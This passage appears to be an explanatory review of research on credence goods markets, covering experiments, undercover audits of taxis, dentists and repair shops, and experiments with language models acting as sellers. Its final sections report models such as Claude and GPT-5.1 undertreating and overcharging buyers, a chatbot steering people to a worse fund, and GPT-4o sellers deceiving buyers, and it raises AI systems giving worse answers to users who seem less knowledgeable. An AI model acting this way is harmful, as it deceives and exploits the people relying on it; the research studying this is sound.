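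| None | Basic | 45% | 18% | 53% | 6% | 88% |
| None | Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 6% | 62% |
| None | Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% | 8% | 79% |
| None | Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% | 10% | 62% |
| Verifiability | Basic | 50% | 16% | 60% | 5% | – |
| Verifiability | Reputation | 60% | 30% | 38% | 12% | – |
| Verifiability | Competition | 88% | 34% | 53% | 13% | – |
| Verifiability | Reputation and competition | 93% | 46% | 36% | 19% | – |
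| Liability | Basic | 82% | 84% | – | 3% | 75% |
| Liability | Reputation | 76% | 72% | – | 8% | 70% |
| Liability | Competition | 99% | 92% | – | 6% | 70% |
| Liability | Reputation and competition | 98% | 96% | – | 13% | 66% |
| Both | Basic | 82% | 81% | – | 3% | – |
| Both | Reputation | 76% | 71% | – | 7% | – |
| Both | Competition | 98% | 88% | – | 12% | – |
| Both | Reputation and competition | 99% | 93% | – | 9% | – |

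Theory predicted that the basic market would have no trade without a safeguard and full efficiency with either liability or verifiability. Efficiency with liability was close to this prediction, at 84%. Verifiability made no real difference, since efficiency was 16% with it and 18% with no safeguard. In the last two markets, buyers earned about 1 per round, although they could have earned 1.6 by staying out.

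Liability helped partly because the computer didn't let liable sellers undertreat, and each undertreated problem turns a joint gain of 4 into a loss of 2. If undertreatment had vanished from the market without safeguards and nothing else had changed, efficiency would have risen from 18% to about 43%. Most of the remaining improvement came from buyers trading more often, 82% of the time instead of 45%. In the markets without liability, buyers had learned to stay away, trading 57% of the time after a successful treatment but only 32% of the time after a failed one.

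### Why seeing the treatment wasn't enough

In theory, verifiability works because sellers post equal mark-ups. In the basic market with verifiability, only about 4% of the posted prices had equal mark-ups, and about 95% made the cheap treatment more profitable. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These look fair because an honest seller and his buyer would each gain 3 on average, but the seller earns 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, so he has a reason to undertreat.

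Sellers who posted equal mark-ups still overtreated 40% of minor problems. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 from either treatment, while a buyer with a minor problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one. A seller who dislikes earning less than his customer can therefore remove the difference by supplying the expensive treatment, without reducing his own profit.

Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck looked for such motives in a further experiment with 128 people, in which the researchers set the prices. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, less than a quarter of the participants acted as if they cared only about their own earnings. Of the rest, some were generous, some were spiteful and some hated to earn less than other people.

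This mixture can explain both surprises. Theory predicts the worst possible behavior in a market without safeguards, so only generous sellers can change the outcome, and they improve it. About 27% of sellers in that market supplied the right treatment in every round. When mark-ups are equal, the predicted behavior is perfect, and the only sellers who can change the outcome are the spiteful and envious ones, who make it worse.

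Under liability, a spiteful seller could still overtreat, but supplying the expensive treatment costs him 4 more. Overtreating also doesn't hurt the buyer if the seller was going to charge the higher price anyway.

Dulleck and colleagues also point out that buyers know when they have been undertreated, because they have paid for nothing, but not when they have been overcharged. Overcharged buyers in this experiment usually lost little, because the two prices were close together. Buyers therefore kept trading under liability, even though sellers overcharged for 75% of minor problems. They also paid more for this protection, an average of 7.8 compared with 7.1 without safeguards and 6.4 with verifiability.

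Some sellers who posted fair-looking prices were honest. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a follow-up experiment in which the computer set prices at random, and sellers with fair prices no longer treated buyers better than other sellers did. Honest sellers had tended to choose fair prices, so a regulator who imposed those prices on everyone would not have made the other sellers honest and would have removed a clue that buyers could use.

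### When reputation and competition help

Without safeguards, reputation raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%. It did not reduce undertreatment, and Dulleck and colleagues suggest that being able to recognize a seller may have made buyers too trusting. Theory had predicted that reputation would have no effect, because everyone knew the market would close after 16 rounds.

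Competition without safeguards lowered the average price from 7.1 to 5.4 and brought in more buyers, but efficiency stayed low because sellers undertreated so often. Undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%. Kerschbamer and Sutter call this rise significant, but it was not significant in the original article's tests. Competition helped more when buyers could verify the treatment, doubling efficiency to 34%. Adding reputation raised it to 46%, still far below what liability achieved alone.

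Reputation and competition were more effective in an experiment on experience goods. Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2012), in *Competition fosters trust*, found that efficiency quadrupled when buyers could identify sellers, but reached only a third of the maximum. Showing buyers every seller's complete history had no further effect. Competition, with a little information about sellers, almost eliminated the trust problem.

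Dulleck and colleagues note that their own market would turn into this game if every buyer needed the expensive treatment. A seller who supplied the cheap one would then be caught every time. In the credence version, a seller who supplies only the cheap treatment still satisfies half his customers, who can't tell him from an honest seller. This fits the theory that reputation weakens as cheating becomes harder to detect, but the two teams also matched buyers with sellers differently, so the comparison is not a clean test.

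Price competition can undermine reputation even for experience goods. Huck, Lünser and Tyran found in *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods* that price competition lowered efficiency because buyers paid too little attention to sellers' reputations. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel ran a credence goods experiment with 320 people, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe. Sellers undertreated and overcharged more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed. Lower prices also made a good reputation less valuable, as Klein and Leffler's theory would predict.

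### Students and mechanics

Most of the sellers in these experiments were students, who might behave differently from people who repair cars for a living. Beck and colleagues therefore had 96 car mechanics play the seller in the same game and compared them with 140 students. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that liability raised efficiency in both groups and verifiability had no noticeable effect in either. The mechanics overtreated more at first, perhaps out of professional habit, but the difference faded as they repeated the game.

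The agreement between the two groups makes it more likely that the effects of the rules carry over to real markets. The rates of fraud are less likely to carry over. The computer showed sellers which treatment each buyer needed, so the game didn't test their skill. A dishonest choice earned them a few coins, and they had no professional reputation or license to lose. The software also enforced liability perfectly, whereas a real customer might have to prove in court that a repair had failed.

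Overtreatment was uncommon in most versions of the experiment, but Dulleck and colleagues think it is a bigger problem in medicine than undertreatment. They suggest several reasons. Doctors often can't set their own prices, and the prices they are given may favor expensive treatments. When a diagnosis is uncertain, a doctor who could be sued is safer doing too much than too little. Insured patients also have less reason to object.

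### Promises, separate advisers and second opinions

In a later experiment by Beck and colleagues, sellers could make non-binding promises. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that sellers who made a promise undertreated and overcharged less, and that buyers traded more. Beck and colleagues had predicted this on the theory that people feel guilty when they disappoint someone's expectations. On that theory, the effect depends on a motive that the seller may not have.

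Greiner and colleagues tested separating diagnosis from treatment in a game about doctors and patients. When one doctor made the diagnosis and another supplied the treatment, overtreatment fell by 26%, but undertreatment rose by 19%. The two effects largely offset each other, and the 5% gain in efficiency was not statistically significant.

Letting buyers get a second opinion worked better. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel set prices that made the expensive treatment more profitable, then let some buyers consult another expert, which significantly reduced overtreatment. Efficiency rose only when a second visit was cheap, because otherwise the cost of the visits offset the savings. In an experiment by Agarwal, Liu and Prasad, experts had to make an effort to diagnose the problem, as in Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model. Access to second opinions led to more trade and more correct treatments, and cheaper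 visits improved the results further.

### When the expert can be wrong

Even honest experts sometimes misdiagnose a problem. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023) studied this with 576 students in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment*. Some experts received a diagnosis that was always right, and others received one that was right 70% of the time. Experts followed the perfect diagnosis in 76.8% of cases and the uncertain one in 70.4%. Buyers were also less willing to trade when the diagnosis was uncertain.

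Ignoring an uncertain diagnosis isn't necessarily fraud. In this experiment, following the diagnosis was only slightly better for the expert and buyer together than giving everyone the expensive treatment. An expert who gave everyone the expensive treatment may simply have wanted to avoid failures, for which he had to pay compensation.

A third group of experts could choose how accurate their diagnosis was, at a cost ranging from 0 for a coin toss to 10 for a perfect diagnosis. A perfect diagnosis was worth buying for the expert and buyer together, because it raised their best joint gain from 90, which came from supplying the expensive treatment every time, to 104. But the expert paid the whole cost. With equal mark-ups, he earned 40 by giving everyone the expensive treatment and only 30 by buying a perfect diagnosis and following it. Across all the prices in the experiment, experts bought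 at least some accuracy 82% of the time, but a perfect diagnosis only 14% of the time.

Balafoutas and colleagues also tested insurance that paid the buyer's whole bill for a premium. With insurance, experts bought less accuracy, and those given a diagnosis followed it less often. Insurance still raised efficiency overall because insured buyers traded about 98% of the time, roughly ten percentage points more than uninsured ones.

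### Experts who avoid an algorithm

Experts may also worry about how relying on an algorithm for accuracy will look. Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, tested this online with 300 people in the United States. In each group, three experts competed for three buyers. Two experts had low ability and made the right diagnosis 50% of the time, while the third had high ability and was right 75% of the time. Buyers could recognize each expert but didn't know the expert's ability.

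After ten rounds, the experts could pay to raise their accuracy to 90%, and the buyer's price rose by the amount they paid. In one version they paid to improve their own skill, and in the other they paid to rent an algorithmic aid, which they could ignore. Buyers could see who had paid. High-ability experts were about as likely as low-ability experts to invest in skill, but much less likely to rent the algorithm.

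A second experiment supported the explanation that experts were protecting their reputations. The difference came from high-ability experts who thought buyers would see using the algorithm as a sign of low ability. It disappeared when only one round remained after the algorithm became available, which left experts with no future business to protect.

High-ability experts did buyers little harm by avoiding the algorithm in this market. A buyer could expect to gain about 57 coins from an honest high-ability expert with or without the algorithm, because its benefit only just covered its price. With an honest low-ability expert, the expected gain was 40 coins without the algorithm and up to 57 with it. Buyers therefore needed low-ability experts to use it, and these experts did so more often when they had future business to consider. The same concern for reputation would hurt buyers if the algorithm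 also made high-ability experts substantially better, because those experts would still have a reason to refuse it.

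## Undercover buyers and service records in real markets

In the laboratory, the computer told sellers which treatment each buyer needed, so researchers could count every wrong treatment. In a real garage, researchers can recognize a needless repair only if they know what was wrong with the car. Undercover studies therefore send in customers whose problems the researchers already know, often because the researchers caused them. The experts don't know they are in a study, and they have real money and customers at stake.

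### Taxi rides in Athens

A passenger in an unfamiliar city knows when she has arrived, but not whether the driver took a sensible route. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and two colleagues organized 348 undercover rides in Athens. Three passengers at a time left the same taxi stand for the same destination, a minute or two apart, and each carried a GPS logger. One posed as a local and only named the destination. Another also spoke Greek, but asked whether the driver knew the place and said he didn't know the city. The third said the same in English. Greek taxi fares follow national rules, so a Greek from out of town would probably know the rates but not the route, while a foreigner might know neither.

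Drivers took foreigners and non-local Greek speakers on detours about twice as long as those of locals. The detours did not differ significantly between the two non-local groups. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that drivers overcharged 23% of foreigners but only 6% of Greek speakers, for example by adding bogus surcharges. Drivers therefore cheated passengers mainly on what each passenger seemed not to know.

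The amounts were small. Detours added less than €1 to the average fare, and overcharging added about €3 when it happened. More than three-quarters of the foreigners paid the correct fare for the route, although the driver would probably never see them again and would have kept any extra money himself. The standard model doesn't predict that most drivers would be honest, a result Balafoutas (2013) stresses in *Don't get taken for a ride*.

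In an early version of the study, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) say they chose taxis because a long detour rarely has an innocent explanation, while a mechanic who replaces a sound part may be mistaken or overcautious. That version covered only 174 rides and suggested that drivers cheated rich-looking passengers more, but the effect disappeared in the full set of rides. The researchers also couldn't rule out that drivers overcharged foreigners for being foreign rather than for seeming not to know the rates. This doubt doesn't apply to the detours, since drivers also took longer routes with Greeks who said they were new to the city.

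### When it helps to sound informed

Knowledge can protect a patient too. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, describe an experiment by Currie and colleagues, who sent students to doctors in Chinese hospitals with identical made-up flu symptoms. The doctors earned kickbacks on drugs that patients bought at the hospital pharmacy. They prescribed antibiotics to 64% of ordinary patients, but to only 39% of those who showed that they knew about inappropriate antibiotic use.

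Computer owners gained nothing from a similar attempt. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, took laptops with loosened memory modules to 119 German repair shops. The laptops wouldn't start and beeped. According to a website that explains such beeps, the most likely cause was the memory, followed by the main board. Some customers told the shop one of these two diagnoses, and others set a price limit that roughly matched the price of one of the repairs.

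| What the customer told the shop | Average price |
|---|---|
| Only the symptoms | €38 |
| A correct guess (memory) | €45 |
| A price limit of €50 | €47 |
| A wrong guess (main board) | €85 |
| A price limit of €200 | €87 |

The correct guess and the low limit made no significant difference. The wrong guess raised the price considerably, even when one extreme bill of €450 is left out and the average falls to €67. The work was the same in every case, because anyone who opened the laptop would see the loose modules and could push them back in. When the researchers later surveyed 30 shops, 26 said that a wrong guess would probably or certainly not make the repair take longer.

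A customer can't tell whether the guess she got from the website is right. If it were right half the time, a customer who shared it would pay about €56 on average, excluding the one extreme bill, compared with €38 if she described only the symptoms.

The Chinese patients' knowledge was more useful because it showed that a particular sale was unjustified. Antibiotics don't work against flu in any patient. If a customer says "I think it's the memory", a dishonest shop can still claim that a module is broken and needs replacing.

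Gottschalk and colleagues studied a case in which general knowledge was of little use. They sent one man in his twenties to 180 dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich, with the same x-ray each time. He had a small patch of decay in the enamel of one tooth, which didn't need a filling according to national guidelines and four dentists advising the researchers. Fifty of the dentists (27.8%) recommended at least one filling. Their proposals ranged from one to six fillings, involved 13 different teeth in total, and cost an average of 535 Swiss francs.

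In half the visits, the patient mentioned that he had uploaded the x-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for an answer. Dentists recommended fillings in 26.7% of these visits and 28.9% of the others, not a significant difference. The patient had let them know that someone might check their advice, but not that he could judge it himself.

His clothes and stated occupation had a larger effect. When he didn't mention the website, 38% of dentists recommended fillings if he dressed cheaply and said he was a student, compared with 20% if he wore a good suit and said he worked at a bank. Each figure comes from only 45 visits, and the difference disappeared when he mentioned the website. The researchers suggest that dentists may have felt closer to a patient of similar social standing.

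Dentists who recommended fillings could offer an appointment after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the rest. This fits Dulleck and Kerschbamer's advice to choose an expert with a long queue. However, not all of the 50 dentists were necessarily dishonest. The advisers considered the diagnosis almost effortless, but the dentists wanted to fill different teeth, which suggests that some had misread the x-ray.

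### What this means for testing AI systems

Like experts who adjust to a buyer's apparent knowledge, AI systems can pick up clues about what a user knows. If only knowledgeable judges penalize a certain kind of mistake during training, a system could learn to avoid it only when the request sounds knowledgeable. A developer who tested the system with questions written by specialists would then overestimate the quality of the answers other people get.

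The taxi study suggests a way to check for this. A tester could submit the same task in several versions, such as one where the user uses the right technical terms, one where they admit to knowing nothing about the subject, and one where they make a confident but wrong guess. An expert could grade the answers without knowing which version produced each. If quality fell when the user seemed ignorant, the specialists' tests would be a poor guide to ordinary use.

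Hiding one's ignorance is a less practical defense with AI than in a taxi. A passenger loses nothing by naming only her destination, but someone who asks an AI system to explain a medical report may have to admit what she doesn't understand to get an explanation she can follow.

### When someone else pays

Experts also respond to how much a buyer seems to care about the price. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe an experiment in which they and colleagues took computers with one damaged memory module to 61 Austrian repair shops. Some customers asked for a bill, and others for a bill for their insurance. The average price was €70 without insurance and €129 with it. About a third of the increase came from unnecessary repairs, which occurred only when the customer mentioned insurance. The rest came from billing extra working time, about half an hour on average, for a job that takes 10 to 15 minutes.

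In another 400 taxi rides in Athens, all the passengers said they were unfamiliar with the city, and some added that their employer would pay. Drivers were about 17% more likely to overcharge the passengers who mentioned an employer, but didn't take them on longer detours. An employer would reimburse an inflated fare, but not the time a passenger lost on a detour.

An adviser may also earn money from someone other than the buyer. In India, life insurance agents earn commissions on the policies they sell. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that when Anagol and colleagues sent undercover customers to these agents, as few as 5% of them recommended a suitable product. Agents commonly recommended policies that paid them higher commissions instead. Anagol and colleagues also found that agents went along with customers' mistaken beliefs about which kind of policy they needed.

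### Reputation outside the laboratory

Schneider tested whether mechanics treat potential regular customers better. He loosened a car's battery cable, lowered the coolant level and removed a tail light, then took the car to garages for 91 undercover visits. He asked each mechanic for a thorough inspection. On some visits he gave a nearby address and said he was looking for a regular mechanic. On others he said he was moving away, and had boxes in the back of the car to make this believable.

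Mechanics charged the potential regular $37.70 for the diagnosis and the departing customer $59.75. The quality of the diagnosis, the repairs they recommended and the price of those repairs did not differ significantly between the two customers. This is roughly what the theory of reputation predicts, because customers can easily compare diagnosis fees.

The mechanics did badly with both kinds of customer, missing at least one of the planted faults in about 80% of visits. Kerschbamer and Sutter report unnecessary repairs in about 30% of cases, while Balafoutas and Kerschbamer say that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. The two figures may measure different things. Schneider acknowledged that he couldn't rule out incompetence. Overlooking a missing tail light looks more like carelessness than fraud, because the mechanic loses an easy sale.

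*What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) uses data from the German Automobile Association's inspections of 134 garages. Only 4.5% of the garages charged for a repair they hadn't done. Such charges were more common near highway exits, where fewer customers come back, and among garages in financial trouble. They were less common where a garage had more competitors nearby. These are correlations, and garages near highways may differ in other ways.

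Online reviews were informative about repair shops' honesty. Kerschbamer and colleagues took a laptop with loose memory modules to 58 Berlin shops that had at least three reviews. Shops with above-median ratings charged €43 on average, and the others charged €60 for the same simple job. The reviews' content suggested that ratings depended mostly on whether the staff were friendly and the repair worked, and less on the price. Ratings based mostly on qualities customers could judge therefore helped predict honesty, which customers couldn't judge.

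This is some evidence that choosing by visible qualities can help protect customers on hidden ones. In this market, a customer who chose a highly rated shop was less likely to overpay. But the link may exist because honest people also tend to be friendly, and it could weaken if shops started trying to raise their ratings directly. Among the reviews that Yelp, the review website, sets aside as unreliable, more praise went with higher prices, as one would expect if some dishonest shops were arranging their own positive reviews.

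### What service records add

Researchers can't send a healthy volunteer for surgery, and they can't ethically let a sick one go untreated to see whether doctors do too little. For serious medical decisions, they rely mainly on records of real patients. Several sets of records show a pattern similar to the one in the undercover studies:

- **Surgery.** The average person in Switzerland was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.
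- **Caesareans.** In the United States, the share of births by caesarean rose with the extra fee that doctors earned for them. It also depended on whether the mother had a doctor or a lawyer in the family.
- **Scans.** Orders for MRI scans for patients in Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, increased sharply after doctors who weren't radiologists bought scanners and could bill for the scans themselves.
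- **Drugs.** Japanese doctors who sold medicines tended to prescribe the ones with higher mark-ups. They also gave up some profit to save their patients money.

The records cover far more people than any undercover study, but they don't include an independent diagnosis. Even if every surgeon is honest, a surgeon's sister may have fewer operations because she is healthier, knows more about the risks, or has a brother who talks her out of them. Similarly, doctors who already expect to order many scans have the most reason to buy a scanner, so some of the increase in scans after the purchase might have happened anyway.

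Motives are just as hard to establish. A doctor with a scanner down the hall may order more scans because they have become convenient, or because she believes they help. If the scans are unnecessary, the patient is overtreated either way, but the remedy depends on the motive, because changing the fee will do little to correct an honest mistake.

An experiment by Lu in Chinese hospitals dealt with some of these problems. Doctors heard whether a patient had insurance and whether the patient would buy the drugs at the hospital, which would earn the doctor a share, or elsewhere. Doctors who expected a share wrote prescriptions that were 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors who expected no share treated the two groups alike. If doctors had only been trying to save uninsured patients money, those with nothing to gain should also have written them cheaper prescriptions.

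### Taking the sale away from the adviser

Lu's results support separating diagnosis from treatment, since doctors stopped responding to insurance once they had nothing to sell. Records from Japan, where some doctors sell drugs and others only prescribe them, also support this separation. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that in a 2012 study by Iizuka, mark-ups affected doctors' prescriptions only when the doctors sold drugs themselves.

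Several East Asian governments have gone further and restricted doctors from selling drugs. Park and colleagues found in 2005 that after South Korea did so in 2000, the share of patients with viral illnesses who got antibiotics fell from about 81% to 73%, while the share for bacterial illnesses fell only from about 92% to 90%. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so the reform mostly reduced prescriptions that patients didn't need. But nearly three-quarters of patients with viral illnesses still got antibiotics, which suggests that habit or patients' expectations mattered more than the profit on the drugs.

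Taiwan introduced a similar reform in stages from 1997, but let clinics keep dispensing if they employed a pharmacist. In 2003, Chou and colleagues reported that drug spending fell at clinics without a pharmacist, but total health spending did not.

Separating diagnosis from treatment can also sacrifice useful knowledge. In 2007, Afendulis and Kessler compared American heart patients whose cardiologist only diagnosed blocked arteries with patients whose cardiologist could also perform the procedure to open them. The second group's care cost more, and their health outcomes were similar because two effects offset each other. The conflict of interest raised spending and harmed patients, but the cardiologists who did both were also better at recognizing who could do without surgery. The theory of separation describes this trade-off between honest advice and economies of scope.

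### Second opinions and independent auditors

Mentioning a second opinion to an expert worked no better in computer repair than in dentistry. For *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) took computers with two ruined memory modules to 103 German shops. Some customers said that another shop had already found a hardware problem, and others added that this shop had called it irreparable. The shops fixed about three-quarters of the computers whether or not the customer mentioned an earlier opinion.

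The average price was €189 when customers didn't mention another opinion, €212 when they mentioned the hardware problem, and €242 when they said the other shop had given up. Only the last increase was statistically significant on its own. Bindra and colleagues suggest that shops may expect a customer on her second visit to accept whatever they say, as in Wolinsky's model. A customer who repeats a wrong diagnosis also shows the shop that she can't tell it is wrong.

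These experiments tested the effect of mentioning a second opinion, not of using one. A patient who compares two dentists' advice may avoid a needless filling even if the comparison doesn't change what either dentist recommends. In a 2017 study at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, Van Such and colleagues compared the original and final diagnoses of 286 patients referred there by other clinicians. They were distinctly different for 21% of the patients. Clinicians tend to refer difficult cases, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary patients.

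An independent check is less useful if the person being inspected chooses the inspector. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2001) studied California's vehicle emission tests, in which drivers choose the firm that tests their car. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed them than to one that had failed them. This gave firms a reason to be lenient, because drivers want to pass and the pollution harms other people.

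Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same power over their pollution auditors, because the factories chose and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan found in 2013 that auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of the 473 factories in a two-year trial, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

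Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the standard. The factories also reduced their pollution, which suggests they had been relying on lenient audits. With random assignment and central payment, auditors no longer had a reason to please the factory, and the repeated measurements encouraged them to measure carefully. Because the researchers changed several rules together, the trial doesn't show how much each one contributed.

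A company that hires a reviewer to assess its own AI system creates the same conflict of interest, and could adopt the same rules. Repeating the measurements would be the hardest part to copy. A technician with a working instrument can measure how much smoke leaves a chimney, but for many AI outputs nobody has a comparably reliable way to check whether the reviewer was right.

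## Laboratory markets with language models as experts and buyers

In the experiments with students, some sellers treated buyers honestly even when cheating paid more. Researchers can write a goal into a language model's instructions, but they can't choose a student's motives. Using language models as sellers therefore lets them compare how much a market depends on its rules and how much on its sellers' goals.

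Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, using the costs and values of the leaking-car example. He ran four kinds of one-round market:

- models selling to models
- people selling to people
- models selling to people
- people selling to people, with the option of delegating to a model

Each kind of market ran with no safeguard, with verifiability, and with liability. The human participants were Americans recruited online, who earned money according to their results. In the markets between models, the sellers' instructions either gave no goal or told them to maximize their own payoff, care only about fairness between seller and buyer, or maximize the two players' total payoff.

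### Models selling to models

Erlei simulated 40 markets for each combination of rule and instruction. Every buyer bought in the markets with liability, and none did in the markets without it.

High prices were part of the reason. A buyer who expects the worst from a seller without safeguards will pay at most 3, but sellers told to maximize their own payoff asked for 5 and 8. They also planned to supply the cheap treatment every time and bill for the expensive one, which would have cost buyers 3 on average.

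The other reason was the buyers' caution. Under verifiability, sellers told to maximize the total payoff set equal mark-ups, with prices of 4 and 8, and chose the right treatment. Buyers would have gained 4 on average by buying, compared with 1.6 by staying out. But they behaved as if they expected sellers to always supply the cheap treatment, which at these prices would have given buyers a gain of only 1.

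Telling sellers to maximize the total payoff didn't prevent every kind of fraud. Under liability, these sellers overcharged 92% of the time, since overcharging doesn't change the total. Sellers told to care about fairness charged the honest price 98% of the time.

### People buying from models

People took more risks than the models did. With no safeguard, 66% of them bought from a human seller, but only 44% bought from Claude, even though it charged just 3 and 5. Claude had instructions to maximize its own payoff. Showing it 300 earlier trades before it set its prices barely changed the share of people who bought from it.

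Buyers knew that the seller was a model and that another person would keep its earnings, but they didn't know its instructions. Erlei attributes the gap to lower trust, in line with earlier findings that people expect machines to care less about others. The gap disappeared under liability, when buyers had less need for trust and about 78% bought from either kind of seller.

It also disappeared under verifiability when Claude had seen 300 trades between people. Claude then charged 4 and 8 instead of 4 and 7, which made its mark-ups equal. The higher price attracted customers, as the standard model predicts, and 67% of people bought, but Claude still gave all of them the cheap treatment. These customers gained 1 on average, less than if they had stayed out.

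Claude cheated even though it had nothing to gain, which is a reason for developers to reward honest answers more than careless ones, not just equally.

People were right to be wary. With no safeguard, four buyers together earned about 4.5 less when buying from Claude than from human sellers, while the four sellers together earned only 1.2 more. Under liability, the market was about as efficient with either kind of seller, but Claude earned more than twice as much for its owners as human sellers earned for themselves.

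### Disclosing the model's instructions

In the fourth kind of market, a large majority of sellers delegated their prices and treatments to Claude. The share who delegated rose by six to nine percentage points when sellers could choose Claude's goal. The most popular goals were the seller's own payoff and the total payoff, and about 20% of those who delegated chose fairness.

Erlei then varied whether the 610 buyers could see the goal. The table shows total income as a percentage of the maximum, a different measure of efficiency from the one in the student experiments.

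| Claude's goal | No safeguard | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the seller, disclosed | 74% | 72% | 94% |
| Chosen by the seller, hidden | 52% | 52% | 83% |
| Always the seller's own payoff, disclosed | 52% | 47% | 85% |
| Always the seller's own payoff, hidden | 51% | 56% | 91% |

Disclosure helped when sellers could choose different goals, because it changed which sellers buyers picked. With no safeguard, a model maximizing its seller's payoff charged 3 and 5, while one maximizing the total payoff charged 4 and 8. When buyers couldn't see the goals, 53% chose the cheaper model, which undertreated them and left them with an average payoff of zero, and 20% chose the model that would have solved their problem. When buyers could see the goals, 11% chose the cheaper model and 58% chose the other. Under liability, the differences in efficiency weren't statistically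 significant.

When every model had the selfish goal, disclosure mainly deterred buyers. With no safeguard, the share who bought fell from 70% to 56%, and more of them chose a human seller.

Sellers may not disclose their models' goals voluntarily. With no safeguard, they earned the most, 1.9 each, when all the models were selfish and buyers didn't know it. Erlei warns that without regulation, buyers would probably disbelieve a stated goal, because a selfish seller could claim to have chosen a better one. In his experiment, the researchers guaranteed that the disclosure was true.

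Even a true disclosure may not help someone who has only one adviser. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was better whatever the market did. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by 29.3 percentage points. The chatbot was about as persuasive when people knew it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. These investors still had to work out which fund was better, whereas Erlei's buyers could respond to a disclosure by picking another seller.

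The wording of a disclosure may matter too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its influence.

### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

Erlei and Meub repeated the markets between models with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They simulated 600 one-round markets, 50 for each combination of rule and instruction, and 240 markets that lasted 16 rounds, with and without reputation. They left liability out of the longer markets because it had already produced full trade in the one-round markets.

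In the one-round markets under verifiability, buyers responded to lower prices and ignored the incentives that the mark-ups created. Sellers told to maximize their own payoff charged 5 and 9 on average, which gave them equal mark-ups, and nobody bought. Sellers with no goal charged 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable. Everybody bought from them, even though these sellers planned to undertreat every serious problem.

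Claude had refused to buy at 4 and 7 in the same situation, so even this basic choice varies between models.

In the longer markets, sellers cut their prices when they had no customers, and most buyers were soon trading. The table shows the percentage of serious problems that sellers undertreated, alongside the student results from the same competitive markets.

| Sellers | No safeguard | Reputation | Verifiability | Verifiability and reputation |
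|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no goal | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Verifiability and reputation together halved undertreatment among students. Among the models, neither changed it by more than 13 percentage points, but changing one sentence of the instructions could cut it from nearly 100% to nearly zero. Students differ in their motives, so a rule can change what some of them do. Copies of one model given the same instruction behave much more alike.

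Buyers also did little to punish sellers for failed treatments. They could see from their earnings when a treatment had failed, and in markets with reputation they could identify the seller responsible, but they kept buying as long as prices were low. Competition therefore lowered prices, which buyers paid attention to, but barely changed the quality of treatment. This supports the claim that choosing on visible attributes doesn't protect the less visible ones, although here the buyers ignored some evidence they had.

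Erlei and Meub also report that reputation reduced total income from about 15 to 10 per round when sellers maximized their own payoff. This is only weak evidence that reputation does harm. Sellers undertreated every serious problem with or without reputation, so total income depended only on how many buyers traded and how many of them had minor problems. More buyers traded with reputation, but the reported incomes imply that only about 47% of those trades involved a minor problem, compared with 69% without reputation. The simulation assigned problems by chance.

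The unselfish instructions also caused problems. Sellers told to care about fairness overtreated at least a quarter of minor problems. As with the envious students, the expensive treatment could bring the buyer's earnings down to the seller's. Sellers told to maximize the total payoff lost money on average without verifiability, so a business couldn't afford to run them for long.

Trade was also more concentrated than among students, since buyers running on the same model tend to make the same choice. Among students, a seller with any customers had about 1.5 of the four buyers on average, while with GPT-5.1 such a seller usually had around three.

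### Markets with other models

No study appears to have repeated this game with a model newer than GPT-5.1. Two related experiments used experience goods.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used the older GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. A seller gained $6 by selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one. In one version of the market, sellers could back a claim with an $8 deposit, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit if it was false. Deceptive sales fell from about 13% of all sales to 3%, although there were only five runs of each version. The deposit rule made a large difference here because the buyer could prove the deception and the $8 penalty exceeded the $6 gain. However, when the researchers added messages about a price war, deception was about as common with deposits as without them.

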